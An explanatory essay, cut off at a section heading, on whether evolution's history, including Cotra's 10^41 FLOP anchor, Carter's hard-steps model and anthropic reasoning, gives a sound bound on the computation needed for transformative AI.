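# What the pace of evolutionary innovation implies for AI forecasts based on evolution

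## Arguing from evolution to machine intelligence

Natural selection turned microbes into people over some four billion years, without foresight or a plan. The evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence (AI) is that engineers, who have both, should be able to build something as intelligent as a person in far less time. Writers on AI have argued this way since the 1970s. Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report she wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, that all the nervous systems since the first neurons had performed about 10^41 arithmetic operations. She judged it very likely that this much computation, or less, would be enough to build "transformative" AI (the TAI of her title), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

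The time evolution took to produce intelligence tells us how hard intelligence is to build if evolution works like a steady search, so that another planet with similar time and similar animals would usually produce it too. If people exist because of a few strokes of luck that most planets never have, the time evolution took here is a poor guide to how much effort a second attempt would need. Fossils, genomes and dated family trees of living things are evidence about which of these is true, so they also matter for forecasts of machine intelligence.

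### Octopuses, aeroplanes and luck

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), Hans Moravec, then a robotics researcher at Stanford, pointed out that intelligence appeared separately in vertebrates and molluscs, whose common ancestor was something like a hydra with a primitive net of nerves. Octopuses are built differently from vertebrates, with a brain that forms a ring around the gullet and an optic nerve that joins the back of the retina, leaving no blind spot, yet they learn quickly. Moravec described a film of one that puzzled for a long while over a lobster in a corked bowl, then gripped the bowl with three arms and pulled out the cork with another. He compared intelligent machines to heavier-than-air flying machines, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built one.

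The analogy rested on the claim that the number of designs a designer must try grows exponentially with the number of parts, unless the designer first perfects small assemblies and then combines them. With that approach, the effort grows only in proportion to the number of stages. Evolution also worked in stages, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs. Since evolution and engineers face the same limits on search, Moravec concluded that anything evolution has built cannot be impossibly hard to design.

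He thought engineers were held back by a lack of computing power. He reckoned that the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations to a million-pixel image every second, while the standard laboratory computer of the day needed 160 seconds for one, making it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec thought that electronics could close a gap of this size in ten years and that machines might match people within the following decade, which did not happen. His figure also measures something different from Cotra's. It is the computation needed to run a visual system that already exists, whereas 10^41 is meant to cover the computation needed to find a brain in the first place. In a 1998 book chapter, posted as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec estimated that the capacity of computers had been growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did during our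 evolution.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution produced it, we can produce AI within centuries. He concluded that AI will come unless something, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it, prevents it. He noted that one could resist the second premise by holding that evolution had supernatural help, needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or needed "an enormous amount of luck".

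Chalmers replied by inserting the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises, so that the first becomes the claim that evolution produced intelligence in that way. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but we can no longer know the first just from the fact that we exist, because anyone who thinks our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky will deny it. Chalmers still found the first premise plausible, though he did not go into the biology.

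### Two versions of the argument

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom did take up the problem of luck. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two arguments that earlier writers had run together. One treats evolution as evidence about the difficulty of the problem, whatever method engineers then use. It goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
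2. If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom accepted the first premise and were willing to grant the fourth. The third requires some confidence in engineers, which has to come from something other than evolution. But for someone optimistic enough to expect engineers to solve even problems that blind evolution could hardly ever solve, the history of life is irrelevant to the argument. It is useful evidence only to people who think engineers are somewhat better searchers than natural selection and want to know how much searching the problem takes.

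The other version is more literal. It keeps premises 1 and 2 and replaces the rest with the claim that we will soon be able to run evolutionary algorithms (programs that vary a population of candidates, keep the best and repeat) with as much total selection as our ancestors underwent. If so, we can repeat the process and expect comparable results, including human-level intelligence. This doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence, only to be able to pay for the computation, and a forecaster can try to estimate that cost.

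Both versions depend on premise 2, which does not follow from premise 1. A process that succeeded once on one planet could still fail on nearly all the others. Shulman and Bostrom therefore spent most of their paper on whether anything in the record of life could support premise 2.

### What a FLOP counts, and what a bound is

Computer scientists measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. FLOP per second is the rate at which a machine or a brain works, and it is easy to confuse with FLOP, the total number of operations. A machine that runs at 10^16 FLOP per second for a year (about 3×10^7 seconds) performs about 3×10^23 FLOP.

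Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their abilities as instructions. They show a program an enormous number of examples, or let it make an enormous number of attempts, and adjust its internal settings a little after each one. The computation this uses is called the training computation, and Cotra's method is to ask how much of it a transformative system would need. In a 2022 summary of her report, the research group Epoch AI gave Google's language model PaLM as a comparison. Training PaLM took about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, about seventeen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below 10^41.

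A forecast can use an estimate of this kind as an upper bound, a lower bound or a best guess. An upper bound is an amount that would be enough, so it isn't refuted if far less turns out to suffice. A lower bound is an amount below which no one could succeed. A best guess, or median, is an amount that the forecaster thinks is equally likely to be above or below the true requirement. People who cite the evolutionary figure mostly use it as an upper bound. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote that he considered the evolution analysis "very conservative", since whatever is special about human brains ought to turn up again if someone could re-run the whole history of natural selection. He defended Cotra's method as a whole in a similar way in a later post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

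Karnofsky's argument depends on the claim that re-running natural selection would usually produce human abilities again, and one successful run cannot establish that. Similarly, if someone once walked from Paris to Rome in sixty days, we know the trip can be done in that time, but we can expect the next walker to match it only if nothing unusual helped the first.

### How Cotra reached 10^41

Cotra's formula is the length of time since the first neurons, multiplied by the computation going on in all animals at any one moment.

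To estimate the time, she noted that virtually all animals have neurons, so nervous systems probably date from around when animals split from other complex organisms. She took that to be about 600 million years ago and wrote it as 10^16 seconds. The figure is nearer 2×10^16, but a factor of two hardly matters in a calculation this rough.

For the computation at any one moment, she turned to nematodes, tiny worms that live almost everywhere in soil and water. Estimates of their number run from 10^20 to 10^22, and she took 10^21. One well-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another), and Cotra credited each worm with 10,000 FLOP per second, a little over one operation per synapse per second. All nematodes together then perform 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP per second. As a check on whether larger brains would swamp the worms,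 she worked out the same quantity for people. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP per second each come to 7×10^24, slightly less than the worms, and for most of the past there were far fewer humans or none. So she let the nematode stand in for the average ancestor and 10^21 for the average population. The product is

10^25 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

Training AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played the computer game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP. By this count, that equals the computation in a hundredth of a second of evolution.

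The evolution anchor is one of six that Cotra used, each based on a different fact about brains or genomes. She gave each anchor a range of possible requirements and a weight, which was her probability that it was the right one. The three neural-network anchors differ in their "horizon", roughly how long each attempt at a task must last before anyone can tell whether it went well.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
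|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32, raised by a few orders of magnitude | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network somewhat larger than a brain, with tries of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable settings as the human genome has bytes | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Tries of minutes to days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
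| Neural network, long horizon | Tries of days to decades | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

The evolution anchor has a weight of 10%, so it contributes little to Cotra's central forecast. It matters more as an upper bound. The first six rows add up to a 90% probability that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough for transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra thought that someone could reasonably put the chance of needing more at 25% instead of 10%, but she could not see how to defend 50%. When she turned requirements into dates, she assumed that if even the evolution anchor's computation was not enough, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

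She is confident in the ceiling mostly because she thinks evolution was wasteful. Machines had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than it took to evolve those abilities. Animal populations are as large as their habitats allow, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and in the wild an animal's survival is a noisy signal of how good its brain is. These arguments suggest that engineers could beat natural selection at a search that natural selection can reliably complete. Her case for the 90% does not address the possibility that evolution succeeded the first time by luck.

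She acknowledged that her estimate was rough, and she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other. She could have lowered the estimate because engineers could obviously improve on evolution in some ways, but she left it unchanged to compensate for things she had not counted, such as the precursors of neurons.

### Shulman and Bostrom's range

Eight years earlier, Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation with insects instead of worms. They multiplied 10^19 insects by 10^5 neurons, the size of a fruit fly's brain, to get 10^24 neurons alive at once, then multiplied by ten to account for all other animals. They took the compute needed to simulate a neuron from a range of published models. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP per second, and one that reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically needs 1.2 million. More detailed models need three or four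 orders of magnitude more than the realistic one, and cruder models that lump neurons together need two or three orders less than the simple one. They estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take a computer running at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second.

That range is a speed sustained for a year, so comparing it with Cotra's figure means multiplying by the seconds in a year. The totals are about 3×10^38 to 3×10^51 FLOP, and Cotra's 10^41 is toward the bottom. But the lower end looks like a mistake. The lowest compute requirement on their list is about 1 FLOP per second per neuron, and simulating 10^25 such neurons through a billion years in one year would take 10^34 FLOP per second, a thousand times the figure they printed. With that correction, the totals start at about 3×10^41, just above Cotra's estimate.

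The corrected range runs from 10^41 to 10^51, and all ten orders of magnitude come from one choice, the amount of detail in the simulated neuron. The range does not account for the possibility that we were lucky and that evolution might not succeed a second time.

Based on these numbers, Shulman and Bostrom were more pessimistic about the literal argument than Cotra's 90% would suggest. The fastest supercomputer of their day ran at 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to gain each order of magnitude. A century at that pace adds fifteen orders and reaches 10^31, the bottom of even the uncorrected range. They did expect engineers to save a great deal of computation, because much of natural selection acts on things like the contest between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. They could not say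 whether this would save 5 orders of magnitude, or 10, or 25. They thought re-running evolution would depend on savings of this kind, perhaps as many as thirty orders in all.

### Steady search or a few rare transitions

Shulman and Bostrom named two extreme pictures of how human intelligence evolved. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with something like people. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path connects them, so perhaps one planet with life in 10^1000 produces something like people. Even then, the people who do exist would look back at an unbroken line of successful ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only where every step needed to produce them succeeded. Our existence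 alone therefore cannot settle which picture is right.

Most of the scientific debate concerns a view between the extremes, in which ordinary evolution explains nearly everything but a handful of transitions were very improbable. The physicist Brandon Carter, in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defined a step as hard if it is unlikely to happen in the time available. He contrasted scenarios that contain one or more such steps with the opinion that intelligent life will arise wherever conditions permit. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes his model on geological grounds. It argues that the surface of the Earth and its inhabitants changed together, and that the arrival of beings like us was more predictable than Carter's model implies, though it does not call *Homo sapiens* inevitable.

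If only one planet in a thousand gets from the first neurons to human-level brains in the time available, someone re-running that stretch of evolution should expect to need about a thousand runs, which raises the ceiling from 10^41 to 10^44 FLOP. If the rate were one planet in 10^1000, the calculation would no longer give a useful upper bound. Shulman and Bostrom made the general point that if premise 2 is false, the simulation has to cover vast numbers of planets.

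Which evolutionary steps depended on luck matters as much as how much luck they required. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) recounts that Carter's original candidates for hard steps were the origin of the genetic code and the last breakthrough in the development of the brain. The origin of the genetic code could have been extremely improbable without increasing the computation an engineer needs, because computers have no use for a genetic code. But an improbable breakthrough in the brain could increase it, since that breakthrough might be exactly what the engineer is trying to find. It is much less clear which case early neurons belong to.

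### A timeline of life

In the dates below, Ga means billions of years ago and Ma means millions of years ago. Shulman and Bostrom give the age of the Earth, the dates of the ancestors that humans share with other animals, and the end of the habitable window. Cotra gives the date for the first nervous systems. The rest are conventional round figures. A date based on the oldest known fossil is a minimum, because a lineage can exist long before it leaves a fossil that anyone finds.

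| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.54 Ga | The Earth forms |
| by 3.5 Ga | Oldest widely accepted traces of life |
| about 2.4 Ga | Oxygen begins to build up in the atmosphere |
| about 1.7 Ga | Oldest widely accepted fossils of eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus |
| about 600 Ma | First nervous systems, on Cotra's reckoning |
| at least 560 Ma | Last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny worm-like animal |
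| about 540 Ma | Start of the Cambrian period, when most major animal groups enter the fossil record |
| about 300 Ma | Last common ancestor of humans and crows |
| about 100 Ma | Last common ancestor of humans and elephants |
| about 6 Ma | Last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees |
| about 0.3 Ma | Oldest fossils that many researchers assign to *Homo sapiens* |
| about 1 billion years from now | The brightening Sun evaporates the oceans |

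Cotra's 10^41 covers only the period from 600 Ma onward, about an eighth of the Earth's history. Her calculation assigns zero computation to the nearly three billion years of evolution before that, during most of which all life was single-celled.

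## Hard steps and what their timing can show

People appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and complex life has roughly another billion years before the brightening Sun makes the planet too hot for it. In 1983 Brandon Carter argued that this timing is evidence that our evolution was very unlikely. He also proposed a simple model of hard steps, which other researchers have since used to estimate how many unlikely steps the history of life contains.

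### Carter's coincidence

Carter compared two lengths of time. One is how long evolution would typically take to produce intelligent observers on a planet like ours if nothing cut it short. The other is how long the planet's star keeps it habitable. The first depends on mutation and natural selection and the second on nuclear fusion, so there is no obvious reason for them to be similar. Yet when Carter wrote, he could expect the Sun to burn steadily for about 10 billion years in all, and people had turned up after nearly 5. He considered three possibilities:

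- Evolution typically needs far less time than the star provides. Observers should then have appeared when the Earth was much younger, and Carter could think of no particular reason for a long delay.
- Evolution typically needs about as much time as the star provides. This would be a coincidence, so he set it aside unless direct evidence for it turned up.
- Evolution typically needs far more time than the star provides. Most planets then never produce observers. The few that do must produce them before the star's time runs out, and they will probably do so late, because a longer wait allows more chances of success.

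Carter chose the third. Shulman and Bostrom restate his reasoning in terms of probabilities. We have no direct biological estimate of how long intelligence should take to evolve, so we should start by spreading our probability over many orders of magnitude. Only a small part of it then falls between one and ten billion years. Our late arrival makes the much shorter times unlikely, which leaves mostly the much longer ones.

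The weakest part of the argument is Carter's claim that nothing would have delayed our evolution, which *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* disputes.

### Why the gaps come out equal

Carter assumed that the path to intelligence ran through a series of necessary steps. Easy steps happen reliably, so only the hard ones, whose expected waiting time is longer than the habitable window, affect the odds. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* he illustrated the difference with throwing two sixes in a row with one die. That takes 42 throws on average, so it is easy for someone who has hundreds of throws and hard for someone who has twelve. About a quarter of people would still manage it in twelve throws, so a hard step can be anything from moderately unlikely to something that almost never happens.

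Suppose a step has the same chance of happening in every million years and takes β billion years on average. The chance that it has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−t/β). If β is much longer than the window T, this is almost exactly t/β within the window, so it grows in proportion to t.

Now suppose there are two such steps, and the second can happen only after the first. The chance that both have happened by time t is about t²/(2β₁β₂). The 2 is there because two independent events fall in the required order only half the time. With n steps, the chance is

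t^n / (n! × β₁ × β₂ × … × β_n).

So the chance of finishing by time t grows as t^n. Observers should find themselves on planets that finish before the window closes at T, so we look only at those. The fraction of them that have finished by time t is the chance for t divided by the chance for T, which is (t/T)^n. The βs cancel, so the distribution of finishing times among these planets depends on how many hard steps there were but not on how hard they were.

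The same cancellation applies to the dates of the earlier steps. On successful planets, the dates of all n steps behave like n points dropped at random onto a line of length T and then sorted. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces. By symmetry, each piece has an average length of T/(n + 1), including the last, which runs from the final step to the end of the window.

The economist Robin Hanson gave an example of this that is easier to picture. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, imagined someone who has one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error, one after another. The locks have from one to five dials with ten numbers each, so they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Hardly anyone opens all five in an hour. Among the rare people who do, the average times are:

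| Lock | Usual average (hours) | Average among those who succeed (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

In the successful runs, the easy locks take about as long as they usually do, but the locks that average ten hours and a hundred hours take the same time as each other. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even a lock that takes a million years on average would open in about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in these runs. Someone who heard only about the successes could tell that the later locks were hard, but not how hard.

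### Counting the steps

The time left at the end should be about as long as the average gap between hard steps, so we can use it to estimate how many there were. Carter first took the window, T, to be 10 billion years, with about 5 billion left. If n is the number of hard steps, setting T/(n + 1) equal to 5 billion years gives n = 1. Since a single planet can easily differ from the average, he proposed one or two hard steps. Later climate models showed that the Earth would become too hot for complex life long before the Sun ran out of hydrogen. With a window of 5.2 billion years and 1 billion left, the same calculation gives about four hard steps.

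One planet gives us only one leftover time, and the chance that at least 1 billion of the 5.2 billion years remain is (4.2/5.2)^n. This is how it changes with the number of hard steps:

| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Chance that at least 1 billion years are left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 81% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 43% |
| 7 | 0.65 | 22% |
| 12 | 0.40 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1% |

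Four hard steps is the best match, but we can't rule out one or twelve. Even with a single hard step, 19% of planets would have as little time left as we do.

Published estimates vary for the same reason. Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, put the number of hard steps at fewer than ten, with a best guess of four. Carter (2007) put it between four and eight and favoured five, or six if life began on Mars and reached the Earth on meteorites. According to the entry *Great Filter* on the web forum LessWrong, a later simulation by Hanson suggests four to seven.

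The estimated number of hard steps also depends on when the window opened. Large animals need plenty of oxygen, which the air has had only for the last billion years or so. If the window opened then, about a billion years of it have passed and about a billion remain, and the estimate falls back to Carter's original one or two. Carter considered this in 2007 and thought it more plausible that life itself had caused the rise in oxygen, perhaps as a result of one of the hard steps. In that case, the wait for oxygen is part of the time evolution took, and the window opened earlier.

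#### Do the dates look evenly spaced?

Hanson checked the model against the fossil record as it stood in 1998. He counted about five periods between major changes, lasting roughly 0.9, 2.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 billion years, and thought these lengths were consistent with hard steps. But he added that the date of the first step is uncertain, because the oldest known fossils come from the oldest rocks that could have preserved any. Complex cells also appeared in the record as oxygen rose, so the fossils might show when such cells became common rather than when they first evolved.

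The reassessment lists the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens* as popular candidates for hard steps. The average gap between them is 0.84 billion years, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. The reassessment opposes the hard-steps model but accepts that this spacing appears to support it.

The even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model predicts equal gaps only on average. On any one planet the gaps should be very uneven. Five points placed at random on a line will typically have a longest gap at least ten times the shortest, so the candidates are more evenly spaced than the model predicts. This may be because people who list the great events in the history of life tend to pick landmarks from all parts of it. Carter's 2007 paper shows how much freedom there is in choosing the steps. He associated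 hard steps with the four eons of geological time, and gave two of the eons two steps each because they were about twice as long as the others.

#### Limits on the number of steps

The model is more useful for ruling out large numbers of hard steps. If there had been a hundred, only about one successful planet in two billion would have had a billion years to spare. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that luck could not have sped up evolution evenly through hundreds or thousands of small improbable advances. Ordinary natural selection must have produced most of the advances between a few hard steps.

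Any fixed delays would lower the estimated number of hard steps further. For instance, if the oceans needed a billion years to absorb oxygen before the next step could begin, the time available for hard steps would shrink to 4.2 billion years, and the best estimate would fall to about three.

The model also makes it unlikely that several hard steps fell within a short period. If there were four, and the last was the arrival of people, the other three should fall at random in the 4.2 billion years before that. The chance that at least one of those three happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.4%. Shulman and Bostrom are therefore confident that at most one hard step occurred in that time, though one is still possible. The chance that at least one of the three occurred in the 600 million years since the first neurons is about 37%.

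### Estimating how hard the steps were

Most of these researchers assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead chose a list of steps and used their dates to estimate how long each one would take on average. They used Bayesian statistics, which updates a "prior" (how probable each answer seems before looking at the data) to a "posterior" (how probable each answer is afterwards).

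They considered four transitions:

| Event | Range of evidence | Date in the main runs |
|---|---|---|
| Oceans form, so life can begin | 4.4–4.2 Ga | 4.2 Ga |
| Life | 4.1–3.5 Ga | 3.8 Ga |
| Complex (eukaryotic) cells | 1.9–1.6 Ga | 1.8 Ga |
| Sexual reproduction | by 1.2 Ga | 1.2 Ga |
| Language and intelligence | roughly the present | the present |
| The Earth becomes too hot for complex life | 0.8–1.3 billion years from now | 1 billion years from now |

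For each step they used a log-uniform prior, which gives the same probability to every tenfold range of waiting times. A step's average waiting time is as likely to be 1 to 10 billion years as 10 to 100 billion. A prior spread evenly over waiting times would put almost all of its probability on the longest ones, while a prior spread evenly over rates would put almost all of it on the shortest waiting times. A prior that is log-uniform in waiting times is also log-uniform in rates, so it doesn't matter which of the two we use.

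Its range still needs limits, and the limits chosen were 10^−14 and 10^10 billion years. The lower limit is about five minutes, roughly how fast bacteria can double. About 9 of the 24 orders of magnitude in this range are longer than the habitable window, so each step began with about a 39% probability of being hard.

They then compared each combination of waiting times with the dates. Because we could only have seen a planet where every step happened in time, they divided the probability of the dates by the probability that all the steps would finish before the window closed.

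In the model with two steps, life and intelligence, over 90% of the posterior probability was on waiting times that give a planet less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. With three or four steps, the share was above 99%. They concluded that if intelligent life elsewhere needs similar steps, it is probably extremely rare, and we may be the only civilisation in the observable universe.

#### Why the dates cannot rule out extreme rarity

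The result arises because the dates rule out fast steps but can't distinguish between very slow ones. If a step took a billion years on the Earth, its average waiting time is very unlikely to be only 100 million years, because the chance of waiting so long would be about one in 22,000. But average waits of 100 billion years and 100 million billion years predict almost exactly the same dates on the planets that succeed, for the same reason that we can't tell Hanson's hardest locks apart. As we assume slower and slower steps, the probability of the observed dates on such a planet levels off at a constant above zero.

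The dates therefore show that some steps may have been slow, but the estimate of how slow depends entirely on the prior. Without the correction for selection, the same data would make it almost certain that every step takes less than 100 billion years on average.

The published percentages also seem to contain a labelling error. The paper's results put 32% of the two-step model's probability on chances below one in 10^24. But if each of the two steps takes at most 10^10 billion years, the chance cannot be lower than about one in 10^19. The percentages fit the stated prior if the thresholds are powers of e (about 2.718) instead of powers of ten, which would make the threshold labelled 1% about 14%. With the correct threshold, about 7% of the two-step probability is on chances above 1%. The headline figure of "over 90%" therefore still holds, but the figures for one in 10^12 and one in 10^24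 do not.

#### How much depends on the prior

The paper acknowledges that its upper limit on waiting times is arbitrary and calculates how low the limit would have to be to change the result. In a three-step model, the average time for each step would have to be capped at about 40 billion years to leave even a 10% probability that the chance of intelligence is better than one in ten. (If the same labelling error applies, the one-in-ten chance is really 37%, and the limit for one in ten would be higher.) The paper considers a cap this low unreasonable when we know so little about how the steps happened.

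Their reason is that a step might need several features at once. If it needs a particular set of yes-or-no features and none of them helps on its own, the expected wait doubles with each one, so a hundred would multiply it by about 10^30. But if each feature is useful by itself, natural selection can add them one at a time, and the wait is much shorter. We can't tell from dates which of these happened. We would need to know how the first cells, complex cells or language came about. A biologist who was confident of a gradual route to each could reasonably choose a much lower limit.

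The paper also lets the origin of life take anywhere from no time to 900 million years, since the record can't exclude a very quick start. Life by itself might then be common or rare. Even so, in a two-step model of life and complex cells, the paper gives only a 16% probability to waiting times with a better than 1% chance of success.

#### Waiting for oxygen

Their model assumes that a step is equally likely at any time once the previous one has happened. This would be wrong if animals simply had to wait for oxygen, so a second version starts later, when oxygen rose about 800 million years ago. In this version, vertebrates could reach land only after that rise, and intelligence could evolve only after vertebrates reached land about 340 million years ago. The two waits become 460 and 340 million years, so faster rates fit much better than in the first version.

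Very slow rates still fit too. The reported result leaves over 60% of the probability on waiting times that give intelligence less than a one in 10^12 chance, though the labelling error probably affects this figure, in which case the threshold is nearer one in 160,000. Slow rates still fit because the observed waits are similar in length to the billion years that remain, and a wait would have to be much shorter than the time left to rule out a hard step. For the same reason, life would have had to appear within about 5 million years of the Earth becoming habitable to show that its origin is not extremely rare. Finding complex cells from 3 billion years ago would not be enough to rule out an expected wait of over 1,000 billion years for them.

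#### What a second origin would show

Finding that a step happened twice independently would be far more informative than finding an earlier date for it. Our existence guarantees that we will find each necessary step happened once, but it doesn't require any step to have happened twice. If a step takes β billion years on average, the chance that it happens again within the next τ billion years is 1 − e^(−τ/β). For a step that takes a million billion years on average, the chance of a repeat within 3 billion years is about three in a million. One repeat would therefore make very long waits extremely improbable, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues showed by adding such a discovery to their calculation. Multicellular life has evolved more than 40 times, so it can't be an astronomically rare step.

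They also proposed a test from astronomy. Red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars, can last about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as the Earth's window. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t grows as t^n, so a planet around a red dwarf should be 40,000 times as likely as ours to produce observers if there are two hard steps, and 1.6 billion times as likely if there are four. Most observers would then live around red dwarfs, and we don't. They predict that something makes these planets far less suitable for complex life. Finding that the planets are just as habitable as the Earth would cast serious doubt on the hard-steps model.

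### What our own existence tells us

All these calculations treat the fact that we exist as uninformative about how likely intelligence is. Philosophers disagree about whether that is right, and the answer can reverse the result. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this.

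Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your "reference class", the group you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because you would find yourself in some room either way. If you then learn that your room is one of the first ten, the probability of heads rises to 100/101, because that was certain if the coin landed heads and had a 1% chance if it landed tails.

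The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before you see your room number, you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this out and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA gives Carter's reasoning, in which the evolution of intelligence on Earth is no evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. But SSA lets us learn from traits that observers don't need. If we thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers, finding it on Earth would make the 100% hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the 1% hypothesis.

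Under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does contains vastly more observers like us. If we began by thinking it equally likely that intelligence arises on most planets with life and that it arises on one in 10^1000 of them, we should end up thinking the first about 10^1000 times as likely as the second. Shulman and Bostrom note that even biological evidence favouring the view that intelligence is hard to evolve by a trillion trillion to one would barely change this conclusion.

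To correct for selection, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues divided by the probability that a planet finishes all the steps in time. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we also multiply by that probability, because the number of observers depends on it. The two cancel, leaving ordinary statistics, in which a step that took a billion years probably takes roughly a billion years on average. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ran the calculation this way, it ruled out extremely slow rates.

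But SIA doesn't favour the fastest possible evolution. If intelligence usually appeared within a few hundred million years, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. Shulman and Bostrom think SIA might favour an intermediate difficulty, where evolution typically takes several billion years and succeeds fairly often.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues declined to adopt SIA because it makes us nearly certain, before any astronomical observation, that the universe is enormous or infinite, and because it favours almost any bizarre theory that implies enough observers. Someone who accepts these consequences has little reason to worry that luck undermines the evolutionary argument for AI. Anyone else has to rely on the biological evidence.

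### Catastrophes and dead ends

Carter's model assumes that evolution never loses a step it has gained. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) dropped this assumption in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* and found that hard steps no longer have to be evenly spaced. Their simplest example has six steps, each of which takes, on average, a thousand times as long as the habitable window. During the first two stages, a catastrophe sends life back to the beginning.

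With five catastrophes per window on average, this makes little difference. With a hundred, the first three steps happen almost together on the planets that succeed and the rest spread out evenly, so the dates look as if there had been only four hard steps. This happens because life has to get out of each fragile stage before the next catastrophe, and it has only about one chance in 100,000 of doing so. On the few planets where it does, the step must have happened quickly.

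If more complex life is also more fragile, hard steps come closer and closer together towards the present. Large animals, land plants, land vertebrates, big brains and language all appeared in the last 15% or so of the history of life. On Carter's model, at most one or two of these could have been hard steps, but with catastrophes there could have been more. Watson had argued that self-copying molecules, chromosomes and the genetic code also came too close together to have all been hard, but Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall showed that with catastrophes they could have been. The possibility of catastrophes therefore weakens the limit on the number of hard steps since the first neurons.

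Their result shows that strong clustering is possible but gives no evidence that it happened. Strong clustering requires about a hundred catastrophes per window, or one every 50 million years, each of which completely undoes the step. No known mass extinction has wiped out all land vertebrates.

They also considered whether catastrophes could explain our late arrival without any hard steps. Their model had five easy steps, which would produce intelligence on 97% of planets without catastrophes, and a catastrophe rate that started high and declined over time. Steps that the catastrophes did not affect then happened early. That does not fit the Earth, where complex cells took over a billion years to appear even though deep water protects life well from gamma-ray bursts, the catastrophes that proponents of this idea usually blame.

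Dead ends have a similar effect. If an easier innovation can fill a niche and block the one that leads to intelligence, the right one has to come first, so on successful planets it comes quickly, however improbable it was. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case that would be especially hard to detect. Nervous systems might evolve easily on most planets, while only a rare design could grow into a human-level brain, and whichever design came first might keep out the rest. Most planets would then fail, but the timing of evolution on the successful ones would not reveal how lucky they were. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could run into similar dead ends, though people are better than natural selection at abandoning a design and starting again.

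## How fast natural selection works

The hard-steps model assumes that natural selection is quick wherever a smooth path of small improvements exists, so only a few improbable steps take up much of a planet's time. If selection were slow even on smooth paths, humans might take four billion years to evolve without any luck being involved. Biologists have measured how fast selection changes living things, and theorists have calculated how much it could achieve in a generation.

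### Darwins and haldanes

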